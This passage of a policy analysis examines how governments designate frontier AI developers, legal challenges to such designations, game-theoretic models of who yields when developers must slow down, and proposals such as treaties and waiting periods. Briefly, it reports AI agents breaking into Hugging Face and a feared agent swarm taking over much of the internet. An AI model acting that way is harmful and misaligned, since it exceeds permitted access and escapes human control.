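Meta won a partial victory when the General Court annulled the Commission's designation of Marketplace, Meta's service for classified advertisements. The Commission had based the designation on data from the previous three years. Five weeks before the decision, Meta had limited the number of listings each user could publish, which removed the criterion the Commission had used to identify business users. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1078/23* (2026) says that the Commission was wrong to ignore this change and had not explained what difference it made.

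Challenging the Commission's reasons is the most promising way for an AI provider to contest a designation below the compute threshold. The Commission has to weigh several criteria in these cases, including the number of users, benchmark results and access to tools, some of which can change quickly. If a provider had withdrawn a model's access to the internet a month before the designation, the Commission would need to explain why the model still belonged in the category. The challenge is harder for a provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, because the Commission can rely largely on the presumption that such a model belongs in the category.

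Even so, Meta gained little. The Commission had already taken Marketplace off its list in April 2025 because the service no longer had enough business users (Agence Europe, *European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation as gatekeeper*, 2026). The court ruled 14 months later. AI models go out of date much faster than social networks. At the pace of the Zalando case, a provider that received a decision in March 2027 would get its judgment in July 2029, when its model would probably be obsolete. ByteDance got a ruling within eight months of suing, but only by requesting an expedited procedure and dropping some of its arguments.

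### Constitutional objections to the state laws

In the United States, a developer could ask a federal court to block a state law before the state enforces it, or wait until the state's attorney general seeks a penalty and then argue that the law is unconstitutional.

The first objection concerns compelled speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel companies to speak as well as its power to silence them. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court has been fairly lenient about laws that make a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells. A developer would object that a catastrophic-risk assessment is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. Whether a model could help someone kill more than 50 people is a prediction, and experts disagree about such predictions.

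The federal appeals court that covers California gave this argument some support in two 2024 cases. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it held that California probably could not make social media companies report on how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it held that the state probably could not require online businesses to assess in writing how their services might harm children. The second case is closer to SB 53 because the law at issue, like SB 53, made companies give an opinion on the dangers of their own products.

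However, both of those laws concerned lawful material that people might read or watch, and the judges worried that the state was indirectly influencing that material. SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each developer writes its own framework. The duty to report incidents looks safest, since it mostly requires facts about past events. The requirements to publish frameworks and risk summaries are more vulnerable. A court could strike them down and leave the definition of a frontier developer intact, but the designation would then carry much lighter duties.

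The other argument is that state laws burden interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states, and courts have inferred from this that a state may not favour local firms or impose burdens on interstate trade that clearly exceed the local benefits. A developer usually sells the same model across the country, so a rule in one state can affect its work everywhere.

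This argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court decided *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although farmers in other states raised almost all the pork sold there. The court let the ban stand and rejected the idea that a state law is nearly always invalid if it has large effects on business elsewhere. SB 53 does not favour Californian companies, and many of the companies it regulates are Californian. The burden of complying with several states' laws is also modest for now. For example, a developer that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours will also meet California's usual 15-day deadline. New York's act is also easier to defend because it covers only models with some connection to the state.

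### The federal effort to override state laws

The Trump administration has adopted both arguments. In his order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the president told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, including on the ground that they unlawfully regulate interstate commerce. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, such as those whose disclosure rules might violate the First Amendment, and to withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them. The order cannot override a state law by itself. The administration needs a court ruling or valid federal rules that override the state's, and broad federal rules would almost certainly have to come from Congress.

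So far the administration's visible targets have been other kinds of AI law. In July 2026 it made a proposal against state laws it considered ideological (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The proposal singled out a Colorado ban on "algorithmic discrimination" that the state had already repealed. In August the Justice Department supported xAI's suit against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). A federal judge was then considering whether to block the ban.

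By early December there was no sign that the Justice Department or any developer had sued over the frontier laws in California, New York or Illinois. The companies with the most at stake have reasons not to. Anthropic backed SB 53, and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen it. The duties are also light, so avoiding the paperwork might not justify any damage to a company's reputation from suing. xAI seems the most likely to bring a case, since it has already sued Minnesota. New York's law may attract a challenge once enforcement begins in January 2027. The state's attorney general, Letitia James, is preparing for more AI cases in general and has set up a unit to enforce state AI laws, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

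Congress could end the dispute by overriding the state laws. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also require twice-yearly audits of the leading laboratories, which would then have federal duties in place of state ones. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

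The draft's wording could lead to litigation. California's rules on risk assessment and internal use clearly concern development, but a state could argue that a transparency report due when a model is released concerns the model's sale.

Obernolte's later FRONTIER Act would also override state laws. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a third version, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Later that month, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). None of the three versions had become law by early December, so the state frontier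 laws remained in force.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American courts have already ruled on one case in which the government designated a single AI developer, though the designation was unrelated to training compute. The Pentagon named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of defence systems. The label imposes no safety duties, such as testing models, reporting incidents or slowing work.

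The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

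The two rulings show that the outcome of a challenge can depend heavily on whether judges see the designation as a security judgement or as a punishment. The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, and judges generally hesitate to second-guess the executive on such questions. The California court looked at why the government had singled the company out. If a developer challenged an emergency order under a law like the FRONTIER Act, courts would probably defer to the government in the same way, unless the developer could show that officials were punishing it for its views.

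The majority's reasoning is also hard to reconcile with safety rules. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and signatories of the Paris Call promised to have that ability for the models they control. If a developer keeps this ability for safety reasons, the government may now cite it as a reason not to trust the company.

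## When naming a developer can settle who yields

So far, designating a developer has mostly meant requiring tests, reports and registration. In principle, designation could also settle who yields when several developers compete and each wants the others to slow down. Once an official publicly names one of them, they all know who is supposed to hold back. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives the conditions under which the named developer would hold back without the threat of a penalty. These conditions are fairly narrow, and a compute threshold meets some of them poorly.

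### Waiting for somebody else to wait

Suppose five developers each plan a very large training run for the same quarter, but outside testers can properly examine only four new models in that time. If all five go ahead, the testers have to rush and may miss a dangerous model. If that model caused an accident, all five companies would suffer from it and from the emergency laws that followed. If one company holds back for a quarter, all five avoid that risk. But that company loses sales and some of its lead, so each would rather another company held back.

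This is an example of n-person chicken. In the two-player original, drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve, and they crash if neither does. With n players, at least m must give way to avoid a crash. When one is enough, as here, the game is called the volunteer's dilemma, after Diekmann (1985), *Volunteer's Dilemma*.

Let b be the benefit to each developer if the testing works, and c the cost to a developer that holds back, with b larger than c. A developer's payoffs are then:

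- b − c if it holds back;
- b if it goes ahead and somebody else holds back;
- 0 if everyone goes ahead.

A developer's best choice depends on what its rivals do. If it expects a rival to hold back, it should go ahead, but if it expects all its rivals to go ahead, it should hold back, since a payoff of b − c is better than nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the others do.

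With five developers, there are five outcomes in which exactly one holds back. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no developer could gain by changing only its own choice. But if the developers are all alike, nothing in the game shows which of the five to expect. Diekmann (1993) calls such outcomes "usually not attainable without coordination".

If the developers can't coordinate, the natural prediction is that they all behave alike and each goes ahead with some probability q. They will leave the choice to chance only if both options are worth the same on average:

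b − c = b × (1 − q^(n−1))

The left side is the value of holding back. The right side is the value of going ahead, which pays b unless all n − 1 others go ahead too. It follows that q^(n−1) = c/b, so the probability that nobody holds back is

q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

The table shows the result when holding back costs a fifth of the benefit.

| Players | Chance that a given player holds back | Chance that nobody does |
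|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 16% | 16.7% |

Failure becomes more likely as the number of players grows, because each relies more on the others. If a player gives up half the benefit by holding back, five players fail 42 per cent of the time. Each player's average payoff is b − c, which it could also get by always holding back.

Experiments support only part of this. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks*, a 2025 paper on how voters gather information, reviews the evidence and notes that people volunteer less often in larger groups. But most experiments have not found that larger groups fail more often. The formula is therefore better for explaining why failures happen than for predicting how many there will be.

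### A public signal instead of a penalty

Suppose an official publicly names one of the five developers. If the other four expect it to hold back, they go ahead. The named developer expects this and holds back, because b − c is greater than the zero it would get by going ahead too. The chance of failure falls from 13.4 per cent to zero, although the official has threatened no one. The named developer gets b − c, the same as its expected payoff without the signal, and the other four get more than before.

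The mathematician Robert Aumann described the general idea, called a correlated equilibrium, in 1974. Players receive signals from a shared source, and each does best by following its own signal if the others follow theirs. Duffy and Feltovich (2010) explain it with a two-player game of chicken in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to the player choosing the row.

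| | Other goes ahead | Other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Goes ahead** | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
| **Holds back** | 3, 9 | 7, 7 |

Without a signal, each player goes ahead with 40 per cent probability and expects 5.4 points. If a coin toss decides who goes ahead, each expects 6 points. Both have reason to accept the result, because the loser of the toss gets 3 points by holding back and nothing by going ahead as well.

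Private signals can do slightly better. A mediator could pick one of three outcomes at random, two in which one player holds back and one in which both do, and tell each player only its own part. A player told to go ahead knows that the other has been told to hold back, and gets 9 instead of 7 by complying. A player told to hold back doesn't know whether the other was told the same. It expects (3 + 7)/2 = 5 by complying and (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5 by going ahead, so it complies. Each player then averages 6.33. A public list of developers can't produce this result, because everyone can see who is on it.

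The economist Thomas Schelling had reached a similar idea. In 1960 he reported asking people in New Haven where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if they couldn't arrange it beforehand. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. Schelling called such answers focal points, which people pick because they expect others to pick them. He thought a third party could create one even where interests conflict. If a traffic light fails and a bystander starts directing cars, a driver waved to a stop has good reason to obey, because the driver on the other road has been waved through.

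The legal scholar Richard McAdams applied this to legislation. His article *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* proposes that a law can change behaviour just by drawing attention to one outcome, apart from any punishment or respect for the law. McAdams and Nadler (2008), in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, add that for this to work, people must know the law and read it the same way, and no stronger expectation, such as an old custom, can favour a different outcome.

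Each developer must know who has been named and also know that its rivals know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of students who each know that their teacher will be late, but may each think that nobody else knows. Once one of them says it aloud, they all know that they all know. A developer on a confidential list can't be sure that its rivals are counting on it to hold back. The European Commission's unpublished list of models and the White House's secret capability threshold would therefore be poor signals.

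A compute threshold could help to decide who holds back even if it identifies dangerous models rather badly. Schelling similarly remarked that the white line on a road could be some way off centre and the drivers with less room would still gain nothing by ignoring it. Secrecy is a greater difficulty, because rivals often can't tell who is above the threshold. A published list of the developers above it would therefore work better than the threshold alone.

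### What changes when a threshold names a group

An official can name one developer, but a threshold covers every developer above it. To compare the two, suppose that at least m developers must hold back. The payoffs are otherwise as before, and a developer that holds back loses c even if fewer than m do so. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) uses the same structure. Assume that developers below the threshold go ahead.

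If the threshold names fewer than m developers, none of them has a reason to hold back, because the effort will fail anyway.

If exactly m developers are named and each expects the others to comply, a single refusal makes the effort fail. Each developer then gets b − c by complying and nothing by refusing, so it complies whenever b exceeds c, just as a single named developer would.

If the threshold names more than m developers, one that expects all the others to comply can go ahead and still enjoy the benefit, getting b instead of b − c. Every other named developer can reason the same way, so compliance breaks down. There are still stable outcomes in which exactly m of them hold back, but the threshold doesn't determine which m. The named developers still play the original game, only in a smaller group, which may not help much. With c/b at 0.2 and one volunteer needed, cutting the group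 from ten players to five lowers the chance of failure only from 16.7 to 13.4 per cent.

Naming exactly m has a weakness of its own, because the whole effort depends on every member. Suppose each of the other named developers fails to hold back with probability e, perhaps because it cheats or misreads the rule. The benefit then arrives only if all m − 1 of them come through, and complying is worthwhile if

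b × (1 − e)^(m−1) > c

With c/b = 0.5 and e = 0.1, the condition holds for seven named developers (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53) but not for eight (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48). The table gives the largest group that meets the condition for other values. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured b, c or e for AI developers.

| Cost as a share of benefit (c/b) | e = 5% | e = 10% | e = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
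| 0.5 | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 4 | 2 |

Even a workable group may fail. If each of seven developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing to hold back, all seven will hold back only 48 per cent of the time.

The obvious remedy is to name a spare developer, but this makes sense only if developers give up little by holding back. Suppose three developers must hold back and the official names four, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of failing to do so. The chance that at least three hold back is 95 per cent, compared with 73 per cent if the official names only three. But a developer's own choice then matters only if exactly one of the other three fails, which has a probability of 3 × 0.9^2 × 0.1 ≈ 24 per cent. It will therefore comply only if c is less than about 24 per cent of b, compared with 81 per cent when three are named. The unravelling isn't quite inevitable if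 developers doubt one another, but each extra name weakens the reason to comply unless failures are common.

A fixed compute threshold will name exactly m developers only by luck. The European threshold had covered 12 developers by mid-2025, while the May 2026 estimates put only two above the American threshold. If three developers had to hold back, the European threshold would name far too many and the American threshold too few. A rule that named the developers of the m largest training runs would get the count right, but somebody would still have to work out m and know whose runs were the largest.

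### What people do in the laboratory

This assumes that players follow a signal when it is in their interest, and several experiments have tested whether people do. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, recruited 103 students to play hawk-dove, another name for chicken. If only one player insisted, that player won $2 and the other got nothing. If both yielded, they won $1 each, and if both insisted, they lost $1 each. Each student played about nine rounds, each against a different anonymous opponent.

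Some groups played without any message. In others, a spinner or a student leader publicly recommended before each round which player should yield, and the students knew that they could ignore it. The researchers counted how often players did what the message recommended, or, in the groups without one, what it would have recommended:

- no message: 51 per cent;
- a spinner: 65 per cent;
- a leader chosen at random: 74 per cent;
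- a leader chosen for a high score in a quiz: 76 per cent.

Players changed their behaviour even when they knew the device was random, which supports the idea that an arbitrary signal can work. The two kinds of leader did about equally well, so a little earned authority had no measurable added effect. This was also a harder test than the volunteer's dilemma above, because a player told to yield could expect nothing if both complied, but 50 cents on average if both ignored the message and played at random.

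Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, gave players private recommendations in a similar game. According to Duffy and Feltovich, players followed them about 80 per cent of the time. Players were more willing to comply when their opponent was a robot that always followed recommendations, even when a real person received the robot's earnings. Cason and Sharma conclude that players disobeyed because they doubted their opponents would comply, not because they cared who earned what. If that holds for companies, a reliable way to check that rivals are holding back could matter more than a bigger fine.

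Duffy and Feltovich tested whether people would follow any recommendation they were given. In their experiment, 192 subjects played the game in the payoff table above for 40 rounds, 20 of them with private recommendations. Each subject saw one of four kinds of recommendation, and everyone knew how often each outcome would be recommended. The last column shows how often both players went ahead, which was the worst outcome. Without recommendations, this happened in 16 per cent of games.

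| Recommended outcome | Average payoff if both comply | Recommendations followed | Both went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one player holds back | 6.0 | 67% | 11% |
| One holds back (two-thirds of the time) or both do (one-third) | 6.3 | 73% | 14% |
| One holds back (80%) or neither does (20%) | 4.8 | 54% | 19% |
| Both hold back (80%) or one does (20%) | 6.8 | 60% | 17% |

People followed the first two kinds of recommendation clearly more often than random play would predict. They largely ignored the third, which was an equilibrium but left both players worse off than having none. Average earnings did not differ significantly among the four.

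The fourth kind most resembles a threshold that names too many developers. A player told to hold back knew that the other had probably been told the same, and could therefore gain by going ahead. At first about three-quarters of players told to hold back did so, but by the end just over half did. This fits the prediction that compliance breaks down when more players are told to hold back than necessary, although a two-player game is only weak evidence of what a dozen companies would do.

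With the first kind, which most resembles naming one developer, 78 per cent of the players told to hold back did so. With a failure rate of 22 per cent and c/b at 0.5, the formula above gives a maximum group size of three. Companies with boards and lawyers may be more reliable than students playing for a few dollars, but they also have far more to gain by going ahead.

McAdams and Nadler later tested law itself by asking 361 people to imagine a dispute over a cat. Each participant and the other claimant had to choose between insisting on keeping the cat and giving in. Some participants were told that the law favoured the other claimant, but everyone was told that neither the police nor the courts would act. In one version, the cat might be put down if both insisted, which made the game hawk-dove. The share who insisted fell from 44 to 27 per cent when people knew the law. In the other version,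 the cat would go to a good home if both insisted, which made the game a prisoner's dilemma, and the share fell only from 66 to 64 per cent.

The theory predicts this pattern. But the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, so the experiment is better evidence that law can work as a signal in a hawk-dove game than that it fails to in a prisoner's dilemma.

### When holding back costs some players more

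Real developers differ in how much they would lose by holding back. Suppose that in a two-player volunteer's dilemma the benefit is 1 for each player, and one would lose 0.2 by holding back while the other would lose 0.6. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each player's probability of holding back has to make the other indifferent. The player who would lose 0.2 therefore holds back 40 per cent of the time and the player who would lose 0.6 does so 80 per cent of the time, which seems the wrong way round.

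Diekmann tested unequal costs and benefits in *Cooperation in an asymmetric volunteer's dilemma game* (1993) and found that Schelling's focal-point account fitted people's behaviour better than random choice did. The difference between the players is a focal point because everyone can see who would lose least by volunteering. An official can therefore expect more success from naming that player than from naming another.

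A compute threshold may name the wrong developer by this standard, because it treats a company with a long lead the same as one that is level with its rivals. A company with a year's lead would lose little by waiting a quarter, since it would probably still be ahead. If three companies are level, the one with the largest training run may lose the most by waiting, because its expensive chips would stand idle and its rivals would be about to overtake it.

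### When naming is not enough

Naming a developer works without penalties only if the developer would rather hold back than see the whole effort fail. Suppose a company values its lead at $50 billion (c) and would lose $1 trillion in a disaster. If it believes holding back would cut the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, its expected benefit from holding back (b) is $100 billion, and the company is playing chicken. If it believes the cut would be 2 points, b is only $20 billion. The company then does better by going ahead whatever the others do, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and a penalty would have to exceed $30 billion to change its choice. The company doesn't count harm to the rest of the world, so b can be smaller than c even when society would gain enormously from a delay.

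Developers' statements don't show which game they are in. Anthropic said it dropped its promise to pause because the least careful developers would set the pace if one stopped alone. This may mean that several have to stop together, in which case naming the right group could help. Or it may mean that no company would stop even if its choice were decisive, in which case naming would achieve nothing.

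A company may also reject the authority behind a list, especially one drawn up in another country, just as some drivers ignore a bystander who directs traffic. If the group needs every member, one such company makes the others' sacrifice useless. Two authorities could also conflict. If Brussels named one developer and Washington another, each company could cite the list that suited it, and neither list would be a focal point. Some players may ignore the signal because they think they deserve to win. In the cat experiment, the law had almost no effect on the 97 people who said they had chosen what was deserved. A developer convinced that it is the most careful in the field, and so should be in front, might react the same way.

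Unlike the laboratory players, who could not change what the spinner or the computer recommended, developers can affect their own designation by making a training run slightly smaller, splitting it up or reporting it differently. How much this matters depends on whether another company takes the vacant place. Under a fixed threshold, if the group had exactly m members, a company that slips below the line leaves it one short and loses the benefit along with the rest, so it gains little by dodging. Under a rule that names the m largest runs, the next company moves up and the dodger keeps the benefit, so dodging is worthwhile whenever it costs less than c. Several companies might each try to stay just outside the top m, which could slightly reduce the size of training runs or just move the work into forms that the rule doesn't count.

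A named company may also refuse to yield if it would lose too much of its lead. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, studied this with 288 subjects in Istanbul, using a related game called battle of the sexes. Both players get nothing unless one takes the better role and the other the worse. A computer recommended who should take which. When the better role paid 10 and the worse 7, the players recommended for the worse role accepted it 84 per cent of the time. When the roles paid 13 and 1, they accepted it only 41 per cent of the time, although refusing could not earn them anything if the other player complied. Many people evidently prefer getting nothing to getting far less than someone else.

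Anbarcı and colleagues varied the worse role's payoff and the gap between the roles, and both affected compliance. An official could therefore improve compliance by compensating the developer that holds back, for instance with public contracts or a share of the others' gains. Companies might care less than students about unfairness itself, but their investors would notice the same gap.

The computer in that experiment was equally likely to favour either player, whereas a compute threshold repeatedly selects the companies with the largest training runs. If five developers took turns instead, each holding back for one quarter in five, all would lose about the same. This works only if a company can catch up after its turn. If AI systems take over much of the research that produces better AI systems, a lead of one quarter could keep growing. A developer that expected this would include the loss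 of the whole race in c, and would probably no longer hold back merely because an official had named it.

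## Rules and proposals that would make designated developers slow down

Only a binding rule can slow a developer that would rather go ahead whatever its rivals do. No designation in force in December 2026 comes with such a rule, and the laws in the EU, California and New York do not limit how fast a company may raise its models' capabilities. Several proposals would slow training runs, the use of AI in AI research, or the whole research budget, and the choice among these largely determines which companies would have to slow down.

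### What existing law can stop

The EU has the strongest power to slow developers down. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request that a provider restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can also request measures to reduce a risk if one of its evaluations has raised serious and substantiated concern. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers to reduce the risk itself, the Commission can make that offer binding.

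A company that had to withdraw a model from the EU market would lose European revenue, but it could keep training its next model, and the competitors that picked up its customers would have no reason to slow down. A binding offer could slow development more, but only if the provider chose to include a delay to a training run. Article 93 covers Chinese and American models on the EU market, including open-weight models, although a recall can't retrieve copies people already have. There is no public sign that the Commission has used this power.

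Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's amended RAISE Act lets an official stop a model's training or release. California could enforce a promise to pause if a large developer wrote one into its safety framework. But the company could later remove it, as Anthropic did in February, and the penalties would hardly deter a company with billions in revenue.

The US government has taken models off the market without such a designation. Its export directive in June made Anthropic's best models unavailable for twenty days, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, but Anthropic could still train new ones. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed, would also cover training.

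### Treaties that ban or license large training runs

The most drastic proposals are draft treaties that would ban training above a compute threshold or allow it only with official approval. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international agreements. Those that strictly limit training set the limit between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. Four of the eight would require an authority's approval before training, and seven would put inspectors in data centres.

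Limits within that thousandfold range would have very different effects. A limit of 10^24 would prohibit even a repeat of DeepSeek-V3's training run. A limit of 10^27 would be ten times the compute used to train most of Anthropic's 2026 models, if McCandlish's account is right, and would restrict only the very largest runs.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how a ban would work. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers drafted one of the treaties. States would prohibit training above the threshold, move all large clusters into monitored data centres, track newly made chips and restrict research that makes training more efficient. People could keep using existing models. All developers training above the threshold would have to stop at the same time, so none would have to volunteer, and companies below it could catch up only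 as far as the threshold.

The restrictions on research exist because better methods would otherwise let developers get around the ban by using less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slow rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in about four years, and at the fast rate in just over one. States would have to keep lowering the threshold.

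Each reduction would make violations harder to find. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites reliably detect facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 operations a day.

A hidden facility of that size would need almost eight years to break a limit of 10^27, but only three days to break one of 10^24. Treaties with lower limits, which would slow development more, are therefore harder to enforce.

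A treaty would bind China only if China joined. Barnett argues that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, so lasting restraint requires verification that all sides are complying. Open-weight developers would face the same training limit as other developers, but the models they had already released would stay in circulation. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so Barnett wants to prevent dangerous models from being trained rather than rely on controlling them afterwards.

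### The powers California is considering

California's November review of its AI laws would allow a cap on recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems) and an emergency shutdown, neither of which is in SB 53. A shutdown would stop one developer in a crisis while its competitors carried on, whereas a cap would restrain every covered developer that had handed too much of its research to AI, in practice mostly the leaders.

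The legislature would still have to decide where to set the cap and how to measure what it limits. Many of the leading American companies are based in California, so a state cap could have a large effect, but it would not reach a Chinese laboratory that does no business there. A shutdown order also could not stop copies of an open model that other people were already running.

### The call to pace the frontier

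In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter about pacing, or deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development without stopping it. The letter is not binding, but employers have reason to take notice because they compete for the same few researchers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since described asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practices.

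Amodei (2026) took up the idea on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He thought spending an extra year or two on making models safer could greatly reduce the danger.

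He proposed three steps:

- each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. They don't slow anything down, but they could tell competitors whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down. In the experiments described earlier, players followed a signal more readily when they could rely on the other player to follow it too.

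The second step has a legal obstacle, because competitors that agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law. Amodei therefore asked for a safe harbour, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: The Week AI Asked Itself to Slow Down, and Nobody Did*. This is a practical argument for official designation, since a company that slows down on a regulator's orders has not made a deal with its rivals.

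The meaning of "pacing" remained vague through the autumn. In mid-November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means", and that this vagueness let opponents attack policies nobody had proposed and supporters promise benefits that no actual mechanism would bring.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei became more specific. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a federal law, whose five principles Stanton (2026) summarises in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

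- **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test every frontier model. The government can block its training, internal use or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** All frontier companies have to give evaluators the access that Anthropic has promised.
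- **A speed limit.** Companies may not let AI build its own successors without human intervention or understanding, which Amodei calls "full" recursive self-improvement.
- **Pacing.** The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The framework described in Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Under its pacing principle, a company whose model reached a capability threshold could not train or deploy that model without matching gains in safety and security.

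That resembles the stop clause in the Seoul commitments, except that an official would decide instead of the company. It would hold back whichever developer reached a threshold with weak safeguards, usually one of the leaders, while a careful rival could continue. Its effect would depend largely on how much potential harm the official required before blocking a model. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would allow the government to block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face did far less harm than that, so an official who wanted to block the models behind it would have had to rely on a forecast of what they might do next.

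### How a waiting period would work

Amodei suggests a waiting period as the speed limit. Developers could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to help improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. The rule would not need to define recursive self-improvement, which ranges from AI that writes routine data-filtering code to AI that designs its whole successor.

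Which companies have to wait depends on what a new model must be "significantly greater" than, which the phrase leaves open. Suppose company A finishes a new model on 1 March and has to wait 90 days, until 30 May, before using it for research. Company B is three months behind and finishes an equally good model on 1 June. If "greater" means better than the company's own previous model, B also has to wait, and A keeps its lead. If it means better than any other model in the industry, the wait does not apply to B. B can then use its model on 1 June, two days after A starts using its own, and A loses almost all of its lead in research tools.

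The second reading in effect designates the leading developer, without any compute threshold, and the burden moves to whichever developer takes the lead next. Developers behind the leader would welcome that, but the leader would have a reason to hide how good its new model was, or to improve its models in steps too small to count as significant.

Open-weight models are a problem on either reading. If a developer publishes a model's weights on the first day, everyone else can immediately use the model for AI research. The law would also have to ban publication during the waiting period, which it could not do in China.

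### What Anthropic is doing by itself

Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model in research aimed at making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Amodei said the 14-day period might grow.

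Anthropic has also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay, which he called "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, including some senior leaders of its capabilities work. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

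In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates how long such measures would delay AI development. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and wants a much greater slowdown. The table gives the median delays in developing an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and one that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | AI that matches the best AI researchers | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
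|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

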